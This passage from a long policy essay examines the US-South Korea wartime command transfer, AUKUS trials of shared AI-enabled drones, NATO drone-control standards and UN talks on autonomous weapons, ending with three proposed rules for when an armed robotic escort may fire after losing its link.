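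In early December officials were also exchanging views on a return to two parallel commands, as in the 2007 plan. Americans would not have to serve under a Korean commander, and it would matter less whether that commander could operate American systems. But assessors have spent years testing a single headquarters under a Korean general. If the allies split it in two, some of their test results would no longer apply, much as trials of one version of a weapon's software may reveal little about the next. The two commands would also need to coordinate with each other during a war, a need the CFC exists to avoid.

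### Why it has taken so long

Unclear conditions explain much of the dispute since 2014. The two sides looked at the same headquarters after the same exercises and reached different conclusions, and they have no public standard to settle the matter. But unclear conditions cannot explain the 2010 postponement or the loss of the 2015 date, because the allies had agreed on a date then and adopted the conditions only later.

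Changing threats fit the earlier history better. The sinking of the *Cheonan* preceded the first postponement, and North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes have advanced since then. Green, in *Korea's wartime control debate could reshape the alliance*, adds the newer danger that China or Russia could be drawn into a war. A growing threat is a good reason to want better defences, but it does not by itself show that an American should command them. An American commander would be preferable if a Korean one would perform worse, or if the change of command would temporarily disrupt the defence. Both are possible, but North Korea's weapons advances do not establish either. The 2026 US National Defense Strategy also describes South Korea as capable of taking "primary responsibility" for deterring the North, with more limited American support.

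The timing matches domestic politics most closely. Progressive governments in Seoul agreed on the first date and are pushing for a transfer now, while conservative ones accepted the changes of 2010 and 2014. Jang Dong-hyuk, the conservative opposition leader, argues that the criteria have to change with the threat, and compares the transfer to a football match that should stop in heavy rain (송, in *장동혁 "조건 못 갖춘 전작권 전환은 백해무익...골대 옮기는 것은 李정권"*).

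The argument over the target year looks political too. Lee's government has aimed for 2028 or earlier, while Brunson told senators in April that a road map would be complete no later than the first quarter of 2029. The gap could be as short as a few months, which can hardly matter much to a headquarters that has prepared for years. But a new American president takes office in January 2029, and The Dong-Ilbo's *Defense talks highlight alliance tensions over OPCON* (2026) reports that Lee's government fears a change of policy could derail a handover after the election.

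Green describes a split in American politics between people on the right who would welcome a quick transfer as a step towards committing fewer troops, and members of Congress from both parties who want to protect the alliance. He expects Congress to require a certificate that South Korea has met every condition. The Dong-A Ilbo also warns that the harder Seoul pushes, the more Washington is likely to ask for. In May Hegseth used a meeting that Seoul had requested partly to discuss OPCON to press for help in the conflict with Iran. There is no evidence that he offered certification in exchange, but when one side badly wants certification, the side that grants it is in a strong position to ask for other things.

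Politics doesn't fully explain the delay. Progressives governed South Korea from 2017 to 2022 and wanted the transfer, but got only the initial stage verified. Most plausibly, threats gave governments reasons to delay, elections changed how much weight those reasons carried, and since 2014 the loose conditions have let each side present its preference as a finding about readiness. With only one alliance to study, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

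### Dates or conditions

The argument for conditions is that a fixed date could arrive before the new command is ready, forcing the allies to either go ahead anyway or break a public promise. A date also lets North Korea know in advance when the headquarters will be changing hands. Brunson said in April, "Political expediency does not outpace the conditions." South Korea can also use conditions to see what it needs to work on, which it cannot do with a date alone.

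Green reports that Brunson's command worries about South Korea's shortages in AI and cyber capabilities, and about its reliance on the United States for 95 per cent of its strategic intelligence. The dependence on American intelligence is serious but not obviously a reason to keep an American in charge, since that intelligence would presumably still reach a headquarters with an American deputy and American troops. The concern would be stronger if the allies moved to separate commands, because the intelligence would then have to pass between them.

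The main objection to conditions is that they give nobody a reason to finish. The United States keeps command for as long as the process lasts, so it loses little from delay, and raising a benchmark is easy to justify. A deadline creates pressure, and there is some evidence that this pressure improves readiness. Lee wants the transfer before his term ends in 2030, and to meet that deadline his government has sped up the deployment of important weapons and moved its evaluation meetings from once a year to once a quarter.

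The conditions for transfer also leave out a risk in the present arrangement. Because South Korea controls its forces in peacetime and an American commander would take over in war, command has to change hands at the start of a crisis, when it may be unclear whether a war has begun. The South Korean deputy security adviser called this division ambiguous. A fair assessment would compare the future command with the existing one, including this weakness, rather than with a perfect one.

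Lee argues that command of the armed forces is part of a country's sovereignty and that a country should exercise it itself. Someone who accepts this may think South Korea is entitled to command its troops even if an American would do it slightly better. Readiness would then affect how the allies manage the transfer more than whether they make it.

South Korea owns its forces, so it could in principle stop placing them under an American commander. Kim Byung-joo, a ruling-party lawmaker, suggested in October that the country declare that it would exercise wartime control independently if the talks failed. Kang said his government could consider various options but that he preferred a transfer based on consultation and trust. His caution makes sense, because a declaration could recover control of Korean troops but could not place American troops under a Korean general. The same limit would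 apply after a transfer. The plan's public outline has stages for passing command to a Korean but none for passing it back, so reversion would probably depend on one government withdrawing its forces or on a new agreement during a crisis.

The allies could keep the conditions and also set a date. They could name a year, freeze the benchmarks until then, and require either side to publish its reason for postponing. They would have to keep some details secret, since a full list of unmet benchmarks would show North Korea where to attack. But it would help to reveal how many benchmarks remained unmet and whether anyone had raised any benchmark since the last assessment.

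### How far the comparison with machines goes

None of the officials and writers quoted above compares this transfer with handing control to a machine, so the comparison is an inference. The two cases are most alike in that approvals become less reliable as threats change, whether the approval is for an autonomous gun facing new enemy drones or a headquarters tested against last year's threat. Updating the test reduces the risk of approving something obsolete, but a certifier who updates it freely can postpone approval forever.

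Both kinds of transfer also involve certifiers with an interest in the result. A service that wants a weapon may prepare the evidence that the weapon is ready, and a general whose command would lose its leading role may help to judge his replacement. The service is likely to approve too early, and the general too late. Requiring two signatures guards against early approval but makes late approval more likely, as the deadlock between the two defence ministries shows.

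The tests are less alike. A military can run the same gun through 299 trials, but it holds only a couple of large command exercises a year. Officers change jobs between exercises, so a headquarters that passes in August may have a different commander by the following summer. No realistic number of exercises could establish a Korean-led command's failure rate as confidently as trials can establish a gun's.

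Assessors can make up for some of this by asking a general why he moved a division, what he would have done if the radar had failed, and which reports he distrusted. His answers may be incomplete or self-serving, but they let assessors explore situations that the exercise did not include. A learned targeting model may not produce a usable explanation of its choices, and testers would have to check any explanation it did produce against what the model actually did. A general can also recognise during a battle that the plan no longer fits and call his superiors.

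Unlike a weapon, a commander can also be held responsible. A government can dismiss him or put him on trial, and he knows this when he decides. South Korea also has a claim to command its own forces that does not depend on a test score. A weapon has no such claim, so there would be no reason to set a date by which it must receive control, ready or not.

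## Allies sharing autonomous systems

Putting a country's autonomous system under an ally's commander is harder than putting American troops under a Korean general, because the commander may not know how well the machine works or what its owner allows it to do. Australia, Britain and the United States have been trying out parts of this arrangement since 2023 under AUKUS, their security partnership. Pillar I of AUKUS is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers shared technology, including AI.

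### The trials of 2023 and 2024

In April 2023, more than 70 people from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in a trial on Salisbury Plain in southern England, in which drones searched for and tracked military vehicles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) names a British drone and an Australian one, but no American aircraft.

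The partners mainly shared software. They built joint recognition models, ran them on each other's drones, added new kinds of target and exchanged the updated models. They also retrained models while the drones were in the air. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) describes the mission as surveillance, so the models only flagged objects. Neither government published how often the models were right, before or after retraining. If retraining introduces a fault, partners who exchange models within minutes will all receive it just as quickly.

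Exchanging models also complicates the legal weapons reviews that Australia and Britain must each conduct. If a British team retrained a model and an armed Australian drone ran it an hour later, Australia would be using software that its own reviewers had never seen. The allies can leave this unsettled during a surveillance trial, but they would have to settle it before using exchanged models in a war.

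Later that year, Australian scientists attacked British and American robotic ground vehicles with electronic warfare and interfered with their optical sensors and navigation. The vehicles stood in for autonomous missile launchers but carried no weapons, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). An ally that did not build a machine is well placed to look for its weaknesses. The partners understandably did not say what they found, since an enemy could use that information.

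The 2024 trial, during an American-led exercise called Project Convergence, came closer to an attack. According to GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems*, a British RedKite drone located opposing forces, adjusting its search as data came in, and a second drone took detailed pictures. An "AI officer" in the operations centre checked the result and authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out a simulated strike. A person therefore made the decision, but GPS World doesn't explain whose rules the officer applied. It also doesn't give the officer's nationality, so a foreign officer may have authorised the Australian drone's simulated strike.

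Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, told GPS World that the three nations could now use any combination of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. This is convenient for operators but requires much more testing. If each country contributes two models and three types of drone, the six models and nine types of drone can be paired in 54 ways. Running 299 failure-free trials on every pair would take 16,146 trials in total. Testers could skip many of these if two types of drone had nearly identical cameras, but someone would have to show that the cameras were that similar.

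### Control from the other side of the world

The partners have also steered each other's vehicles. In October 2024 operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. In July 2025 a centre in Australia controlled *Excalibur*, a 12-metre uncrewed British submarine whose home port, Plymouth, is more than 10,000 miles from the centre (Royal Navy (2025)).

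The Australian Department of Defence (2025) emphasises the other half of that demonstration, in which Australia handed mission control back to Britain. Returning control matters as much as lending it, but here both sides wanted the handover. A more revealing test would be one in which the link fails during the loan, or Britain wants its submarine back in the middle of an Australian operation. A commander would want to be sure that the vehicle won't be withdrawn, which conflicts with the owner's wish to be able to recall it at any moment. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that some policymakers in Westminster already have a similar worry about "kill switches" in American technology.

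Later trials were larger and involved more weapons. In late 2025 the partners tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast, and the OWL-B, an Australian one-way attack drone, struck a target. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) does not mention who or what selected the target.

In March 2026 the three armies returned to Salisbury Plain with swarms of up to six drones, where earlier exercises had used two. Operators assigned an area, and the drones divided it up, scanned it and sent back pictures (Australian Department of Defence (2026)). Soldiers improved the models by repeatedly confirming or correcting what the models had identified among the trees, and the partners again exchanged retrained models. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) explains that each country's drones sent data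 to a national server, which passed it to the other two countries. The nations took turns flying, so the trial tested data sharing more than it tested whether one commander could direct a mixed swarm.

The British Army also says that getting three countries to agree on what a swarm may and may not do is "a key part" of this experiment. It compares these rules to the orders a soldier receives before acting. This is the most relevant information any of the partners has reported, but the army did not publish the rules or say whether the countries agreed on any.

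In October 2026 the partners tested more than 40 technologies off southern California, with live fire. The US Navy did not identify them, according to The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems*. One vehicle may soon carry equipment from several countries. In May the three defence ministers announced a project to develop sensors and weapons that all three nations' underwater vehicles can carry, with the first due in service in 2027 (UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*).

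Nearly all of this information comes from the press offices of the governments involved, which have reported successes but no error rates. Britain's Commons Defence Committee, however, warned that Pillar II had yet to deliver on its promise, as Paul reports in *UK to develop cutting-edge underwater drone tech with US and Australia*. The trials are good evidence that allies can exchange models, data and control of a vehicle, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the shared systems are and almost none about who may authorize them to attack.

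### The NATO standard for controlling drones

To take over an ally's drone, an operator needs a control station that can communicate with it. NATO's standard for this, STANAG 4586, specifies the messages that pass between a control station and an uncrewed aircraft. A software module translates these messages into the commands that a particular aircraft uses, so one country's station can in principle fly another country's drone. The standard defines five levels of control.

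| Level | What the receiving station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data, such as video, through another station |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Also control the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Also control the flight, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery |

A station requests a level, and the module grants or refuses it. For example, a Dutch crew could watch a British drone's video at level 2, take over flying it at level 4 to follow a convoy, and then hand it back to the British crew for landing. Steering *Excalibur* from Australia was roughly the underwater equivalent of level 4.

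All five levels describe how control passes between people, not whether a machine is ready to act without them. A drone under level 5 control may have no autonomy, and a drone that chooses its own targets may send an ally only video. A crew with level 4 control knows it can steer the drone, but doesn't know how often the recognition software mistakes a bus for a truck or whether the owner allows the drone to attack by itself.

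### National caveats

A country that gives an allied commander operational control of its forces normally keeps the right to take them back. It may also set limits, called national caveats, on what those forces may do. Germany, for example, kept most of its troops in Afghanistan in the quieter north. In coalition air campaigns, an officer from each country may hold a "red card", the power to keep that country's aircraft out of a particular mission.

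Caveats frustrate commanders, who have to plan around them, but each government answers at home for what its forces do, whoever gave the order.

Caveats work partly because soldiers know their government's rules and can refuse an order that breaks them. A drone will stay within those rules only if somebody has written the limit into its software or kept a way to block the action. The red card suits missions that planners prepare hours ahead, but not defense against a missile that leaves a crew 12 seconds to decide. Caveats for automatic weapons therefore have to take effect before the engagement. They also have to be exact, because an engineer must convert a rule such as "no automatic attacks near civilians", which an officer could interpret on the spot, into a specific distance.

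### Two allies on one network

Suppose states A and B defend a port together under a commander from A. Each has a radar and a launcher, and both feed the same network. State A permits automatic engagement of any drone that enters a marked area. State B requires a person to approve each target, which takes eight seconds. Twenty attack drones arrive together, and the defenders have 60 seconds to stop them. Assume that a launcher in automatic mode can fire every four seconds and that every shot hits.

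**The strictest rule for everyone.** If both states follow B's rule, each launcher fires seven times, so they stop 14 drones and six reach the port. A's soldiers may die because of a rule their own government never adopted. Human approval may also add little control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, discusses "nominal" control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy but lacks the time or understanding to affect the outcome. An operator who approves a target every eight seconds for a minute could easily have only nominal control.

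It may also be unclear which rule is strictest. If A also forbids its crews to approve a target that only a foreign radar has detected, neither state's rules are stricter in every respect. If the allies then combine all the restrictions, A's launcher cannot fire at a drone that only B's radar has detected, even though A's own rules would have let it fire automatically and B's would have let a person approve the shot.

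**Each nation sets the rule for its own weapons.** Caveats usually work this way, and this option performs best in the example. A's launcher can fire 15 times and B's can fire seven times, which is enough for all 20 drones. But the network can undermine B's rule without breaking it. Suppose B's radar detects a rescue helicopter, B's software labels it a hostile drone, and A's launcher automatically fires at it because of the label. B's launcher hasn't fired, but B's equipment identified the target and no person in either force approved it. Software that assigns each target to the fastest available launcher would make it routine for A's launcher to fire automatically at targets B identified, because it would send most targets to A.

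B could forbid A's automatic launcher to use B's data, but this could let a drone through. If eight of the 20 drones are visible only to B's radar, B's launcher has to deal with all eight and has time for only seven. The rule also works only if every weapon has one nationality. An Australian underwater vehicle that carries a British payload and runs a model retrained by Americans would be hard to assign to one country.

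The allies could instead authorise one officer to certify that the conditions for automatic fire hold for both launchers. This is quick and makes clear who decided. But certifying the conditions is not the same as approving each target, so B would have to give up its rule. If B keeps a veto, there are again two certifiers, who can deadlock as the American and South Korean defence ministers have.

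The officer may also lack the evidence to decide well, since B's test results may be secret or may not apply. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* ties dependability to a given context, including the mission, the environment and human involvement. By that reasoning, evidence that B's launcher is dependable when a person approves each shot does not show that it is dependable in automatic mode. An officer from A who relied on that evidence could make a mistake that B's government would have to answer for.

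Letting each ally apply its own rules to its own weapons seems the least bad of the three options, because it stops the attack without forcing either government to abandon its policy. But it protects B's policy only if the allies also agree on what automatic weapons may do with shared data.

### British and Australian policy

Britain and Australia do not exactly match A and B. In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British defence ministry opposed systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". That wording doesn't require a person to approve each target. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the ministry's research laboratory but do not speak for it, argue that when communications fail or attacks are too fast, control in advance may be the only feasible kind. People can limit where, when and how a system acts,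 and set the conditions under which it must abort.

In 2024 the UK government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under this definition, a drone that chose its own targets would not count as fully autonomous if the government considered the limits that people set before launch to be appropriate involvement.

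In 2026 there were signs that British practice might loosen. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June that defence officials were considering dropping a requirement that humans always choose targets. But in its source, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, armed forces minister Al Carns said that Britain had strict rules and would stick to them. MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) claims that the government's Defence Investment Plan of 30 June went further and allowed some future weapons to strike without approval for each target, but MiGFlug is a commercial aviation blog and weak evidence for such a large change.

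According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain would use autonomous weapons with context-appropriate human involvement. This latest official statement repeats the phrase Britain used before, but its diplomatic position has changed more clearly. Britain used to regard existing humanitarian law as sufficient, and it has now joined a UN consensus on preparing a new instrument, which could be legally binding.

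Australia has published less that would help an ally. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes Australia's position in the UN talks as "permissive in form". Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in September 2025. Its 2019 paper for the same talks describes a "system of control" that runs from design and testing through training to the orders for an operation, so that control does not depend on a single moment of approval. The two British scientists recommend a similar approach.

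Under their published policies, both countries are closer to A than to B, because neither requires a person to approve every target. Their classified rules of engagement may be much stricter, and may differ from each other. Under American policy, the level of human judgment is also decided separately for each weapon. An Australian officer who took command of a British drone could not learn from Britain's published policy whether the drone may attack a target that nobody has approved, and would have to ask the British.

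## Proposed rules for when control may pass

Allies would have fewer questions about each other's weapons if every country followed the same rules on when a machine may attack. Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon and on some duties of the people who use one. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn these points into an instrument, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

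### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A group of government experts, open to all 128 member states, had three years to draft the text. It adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the result as non-binding.

The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. A weapon could meet this description even if a person had set its target parameters, or if it only damaged equipment.

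Delegates argued over the wording of the description until the last evening. Hours before they adopted the report, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded how the group understood it. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design. On this reading, a Phalanx gun fits the description even while its crew keeps it in manual mode, although switching modes changes who decides each engagement.

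The description excludes weapons that engage only a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. The chair gave a particular formation, rather than a category of targets, as an example of such a group. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, and both are hard to apply to tanks that scatter after a scout has spotted them.

Ireland called this exception a loophole. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate argued that the operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer and farther the system operates. Suppose a commander checks an area for civilian traffic and then launches a drone. A car driving at 60 kilometres an hour could have arrived from 10 kilometres away after ten minutes and from 60 kilometres away after an hour, so the area from which new traffic could have arrived is 36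 times as large after an hour.

Brazil suggested tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred the phrase "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine every target in the group. The chair's statement on the final evening still used "specific group of targets".

### Human judgment and control

Many governments and campaigners want the rules to require "meaningful human control", a phrase popularised by the British campaign group Article 36 from 2013 onwards. The phrase is meant to exclude token control, such as a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on. On most accounts, the person in control must understand the weapon and the situation, and have enough time and the means to change the outcome.

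The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably fail this test, although it could have held fire. But the phrase does not specify how much understanding or time is enough. ThePrint reported in March that the experts' draft used different wording, "context appropriate human judgment and control". This has the same weakness as the American phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, because someone still has to decide what suits the context.

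The July draft had more detail. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the parts the Red Cross most wanted to keep, including specific measures for exercising human judgment and control, tests in "realistic and variable" environments, and a requirement that the weapon identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way.

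According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on the changes.

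The chair's summary a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is more positive. He said the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This keeps part of the idea of predictability, but the duty is weaker than it first appears, because an engineer with a week to study a weapon may be able to understand it when the captain who switches it on does not. Another United Nations transcript shows that the chair had changed the wording on 3 September because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure.

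The order of the words also affects whether the control has to be human. In a statement during the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair's later summary refers to "control and human judgment". If only the judgment has to be human, a government could argue that software that keeps a drone inside a boundary provides the control.

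Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control by a person, or as ruling out autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. If other states read it the same way, most human control could take place before the weapon is launched.

### The decision in November

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the one that began on 16 November had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit machines killing without human control.

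UN talks on autonomous weapons ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains. Over the two years to 2028, a group of experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

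The treaty's supporters were in the majority. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, which the Red Cross says calls for negotiating an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, puts support for binding rules in November at around 100 countries, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. These figures measure different commitments, and voting for a resolution is easier than accepting limits on one's own weapons. None of the majorities was enough because the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

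Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other coalitions did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties.

### A treaty, existing law, or specific limits

Austria argued at the September preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) adds that states should act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. Bangladesh said that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security, and that delay would let technology overtake the points they already agree on.

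A treaty would help most with the first problem if its terms were precise. If it required only context-appropriate control, two allies could both comply and still have incompatible rules for the same launcher.

Russia replies that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons, and that it has seen no convincing argument for more restrictions. It accepts that people must keep control but wants each state to choose how. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States also favours national guidelines. They are right that the law still applies when a machine is in control, since a deliberate attack on a bus full of civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine aims the missile. But existing law has no rule on how long a drone may search or how often it may be wrong, so relying on it leaves each force to write its own transfer conditions.

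The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with two limits that the experts' text lacks. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, purpose or use, which can change. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, when a weapon relying on the morning's information might strike it.

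Both limits are much easier to check than "appropriate" control, because they concern what the weapon looks for. But under them, an enemy that moved its ammunition in ordinary delivery vans would be safe from autonomous weapons, though not from a pilot who had identified a particular van. That enemy would then have a reason to use more vans, which could put other van drivers in danger. The restriction still seems sensible for weapons that search by themselves, because a van's appearance on camera gives almost no indication of its cargo.

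### Each state reviews its own weapons

States will probably judge for themselves whether their weapons comply with whatever rules are adopted. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to review whether using a weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. They need not publish their reviews or let anyone check them, and they usually keep them secret. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, so the article does not bind them, though the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy.

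Secrecy in legal reviews is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons than for rifles. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume that a soldier will choose the target, but a lawyer reviewing a weapon that chooses its own targets must also judge how well it tells a truck from an ambulance, and in which surroundings. If the reviews are secret, two states could test the same autonomous weapon, disagree about whether it is lawful, and never find out. The reviewers also work for the government that wants the weapon, while the people most at risk from a bad review may live in another country.

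States answer that outsiders would learn too much, since detailed results could show an enemy which camouflage works or when a gun will not fire. Türkiye insisted in September that each state conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report require it to share source code or training data. A government can add that it is already responsible for any unlawful attack by its forces, but this is less reassuring when the evidence of what went wrong is also secret.

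Security is a good reason to withhold a weapon's weaknesses, but not the method used to review it. A government could publish the questions its lawyers ask, the evidence they need and the number of weapons they have rejected.

A state could also show how it would decide a fictional case. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the September session at which a UN research institute took delegates through realistic scenarios and the legal questions they raise. If states published their answers, allies could compare standards without seeing each other's weapons. They might learn, for example, that one government would approve a drone that mistakes one bus in 100 for a military truck, while another would refuse anything worse than one in 10,000.

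### A convoy loses its link

A legal review covers a type of weapon, but someone must also decide when a particular weapon may act alone. Three proposed rules for that decision give different results in a hypothetical case.

An army sends six uncrewed supply trucks along a road with an armed robotic vehicle as escort. The escort's gun can find and shoot at drones and vehicles by itself, but an operator at a distant base normally approves every shot by radio. Jamming cuts the link when the convoy is a kilometre from a village. A small drone then flies towards the trucks from the village, and a pickup drives out behind it. The drone may be carrying a bomb or medicine for an aid group, and the pickup may be carrying fighters or a wounded farmer. If the drone is 600 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second, it will reach the trucks in 30 seconds.

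### Strict control as the default

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, set out the first proposal in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They argue that the required level of human control should depend on the weapon and how forces use it. They reject a single level for all weapons because one strict enough for an attack on a town would make some missile defences useless.

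They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

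Whatever level of human control applies, it must help to stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, keep someone legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and property.

The stricter levels of human control would apply by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. Forces could use a lower level only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement, so the burden of proof would be on whoever wants more autonomy. A state that fails to reach agreement with others would have to keep to the strict default, whereas at present it can set its own level.

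In the convoy, no person can approve a shot, so the gun must hold fire. Even if states had listed an exception for guns that defend vehicles against drones while a person supervises, it would not apply, because the supervisor has lost the link. The trucks could still stop, turn back or release smoke.

The rule is clear, and it protects the farmer and the medicine. If the drone carries a bomb, the army may lose some trucks but no crew, a much smaller loss than it would risk by holding fire on the patrol boat. Losing the trucks could still be serious if soldiers at the end of the road were running out of ammunition. An enemy that knew the rule could also jam every convoy and attack it safely. The army could put an operator in a crewed vehicle close behind, but that would expose the operator to attack.

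Political agreement would be harder to reach, because states that would not accept the word "negotiate" in November are unlikely to accept a default that forbids everything they have not yet agreed to allow. A single army could adopt the scale and the default on its own, but it would then also decide the exceptions.

### A commander's advance directive

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" that would let a commander authorise a system's actions before an operation. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they later became unable to decide. She intends it for fighting too fast for a person to follow and for operations so slow that nobody could stay alert throughout. The commander could deliberate properly beforehand, and the directive would record who took responsibility for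 what.

A directive for the convoy might apply only on this road, only until six in the evening, and only once the link has been down for 20 seconds. During that time the gun

- may fire at drones that come within 500 metres and are approaching the trucks
- may not fire at vehicles or people
- may not fire in the direction of the village
- must wait for approval again as soon as the link returns.

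Under this directive, the gun may not fire on the pickup. It may not fire on the drone while the village is behind it, but it may if the drone circles to the other side of the road. Two officers who read the list would probably agree on nearly all of this, so the condition is precise. The condition can also suit the place, because the commander may know that the enemy uses small drones here and that the village lies north of the road.

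The quality of a directive depends heavily on the commander who writes it. A hurried commander might copy last week's directive for a different road, or authorise fire at "any threat", which would bring back the vagueness that recording the directive should remove. An army could reduce this danger by requiring a second officer to review each directive and by setting limits that no commander may exceed.

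### Autonomy by phase and complexity

A third proposal, written at the US National Defense University, would vary a system's autonomy with the mission's phase and complexity. This is attractive because risks can differ greatly within one mission. A convoy may spend three hours in empty desert and ten minutes beside a school, and a single level of autonomy would be too low for the desert or too high for the school.

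Planners could apply this to the convoy with a simple table.

| Phase | Few people or vehicles in view | Many people or vehicles in view |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | The gun may fire at drones by itself | A person must approve each shot |
| Within three kilometres of a village | A person must approve each shot | The gun stays locked |
| Unloading | A person must approve each shot | The gun stays locked |

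Because the convoy is a kilometre from the village, the gun needs approval to fire. The link is down, so it cannot get approval and holds fire. Ten kilometres earlier, it could have shot at the same drone without approval. Planners set these rules before departure, but while the link is down, the convoy's own equipment has to determine which box of the table applies.

The proposal is weakest when the escort misjudges its position or surroundings. Jamming often disrupts satellite navigation as well as radio, so the escort may wrongly place itself on the open road. Its cameras may also miss people under trees, causing it to rate a crowded scene as a simple one. Either error would give the gun more freedom when it should have less. Planners could reduce the danger by applying the strictest box whenever the escort's position is uncertain or its cameras have a poor view, but this would not help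 when the escort fails to detect the problem.

| | Strict default | Advance directive | Phase and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | States agree on exceptions, and officers apply them | The commander who signs the directive | Planners set the levels, and the convoy's sensors choose among them |
| How precise the condition is | Very precise, unless an exception is vague | As precise as the commander makes it | Precise for distance, less so for complexity |
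| What happens to the drone | The gun holds fire | The gun may fire once the village is no longer behind the drone | The gun holds fire near the village |
| What happens in an unforeseen situation | The gun holds fire | The result depends on what the directive says about cases it does not list | The result depends on whether the sensors notice that the scene has changed |

An army could also combine the proposals. Its systems would hold fire by default, a commander could permit specific exceptions in a directive, and those exceptions would lapse near villages. That would be safer than any directive that permits whatever it does not forbid.

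### What the commander did not foresee

The main objection to any advance authorisation is that a commander cannot meaningfully agree to an event he or she never considered. The law professor Aurel Sari sets out a legal version of this objection in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

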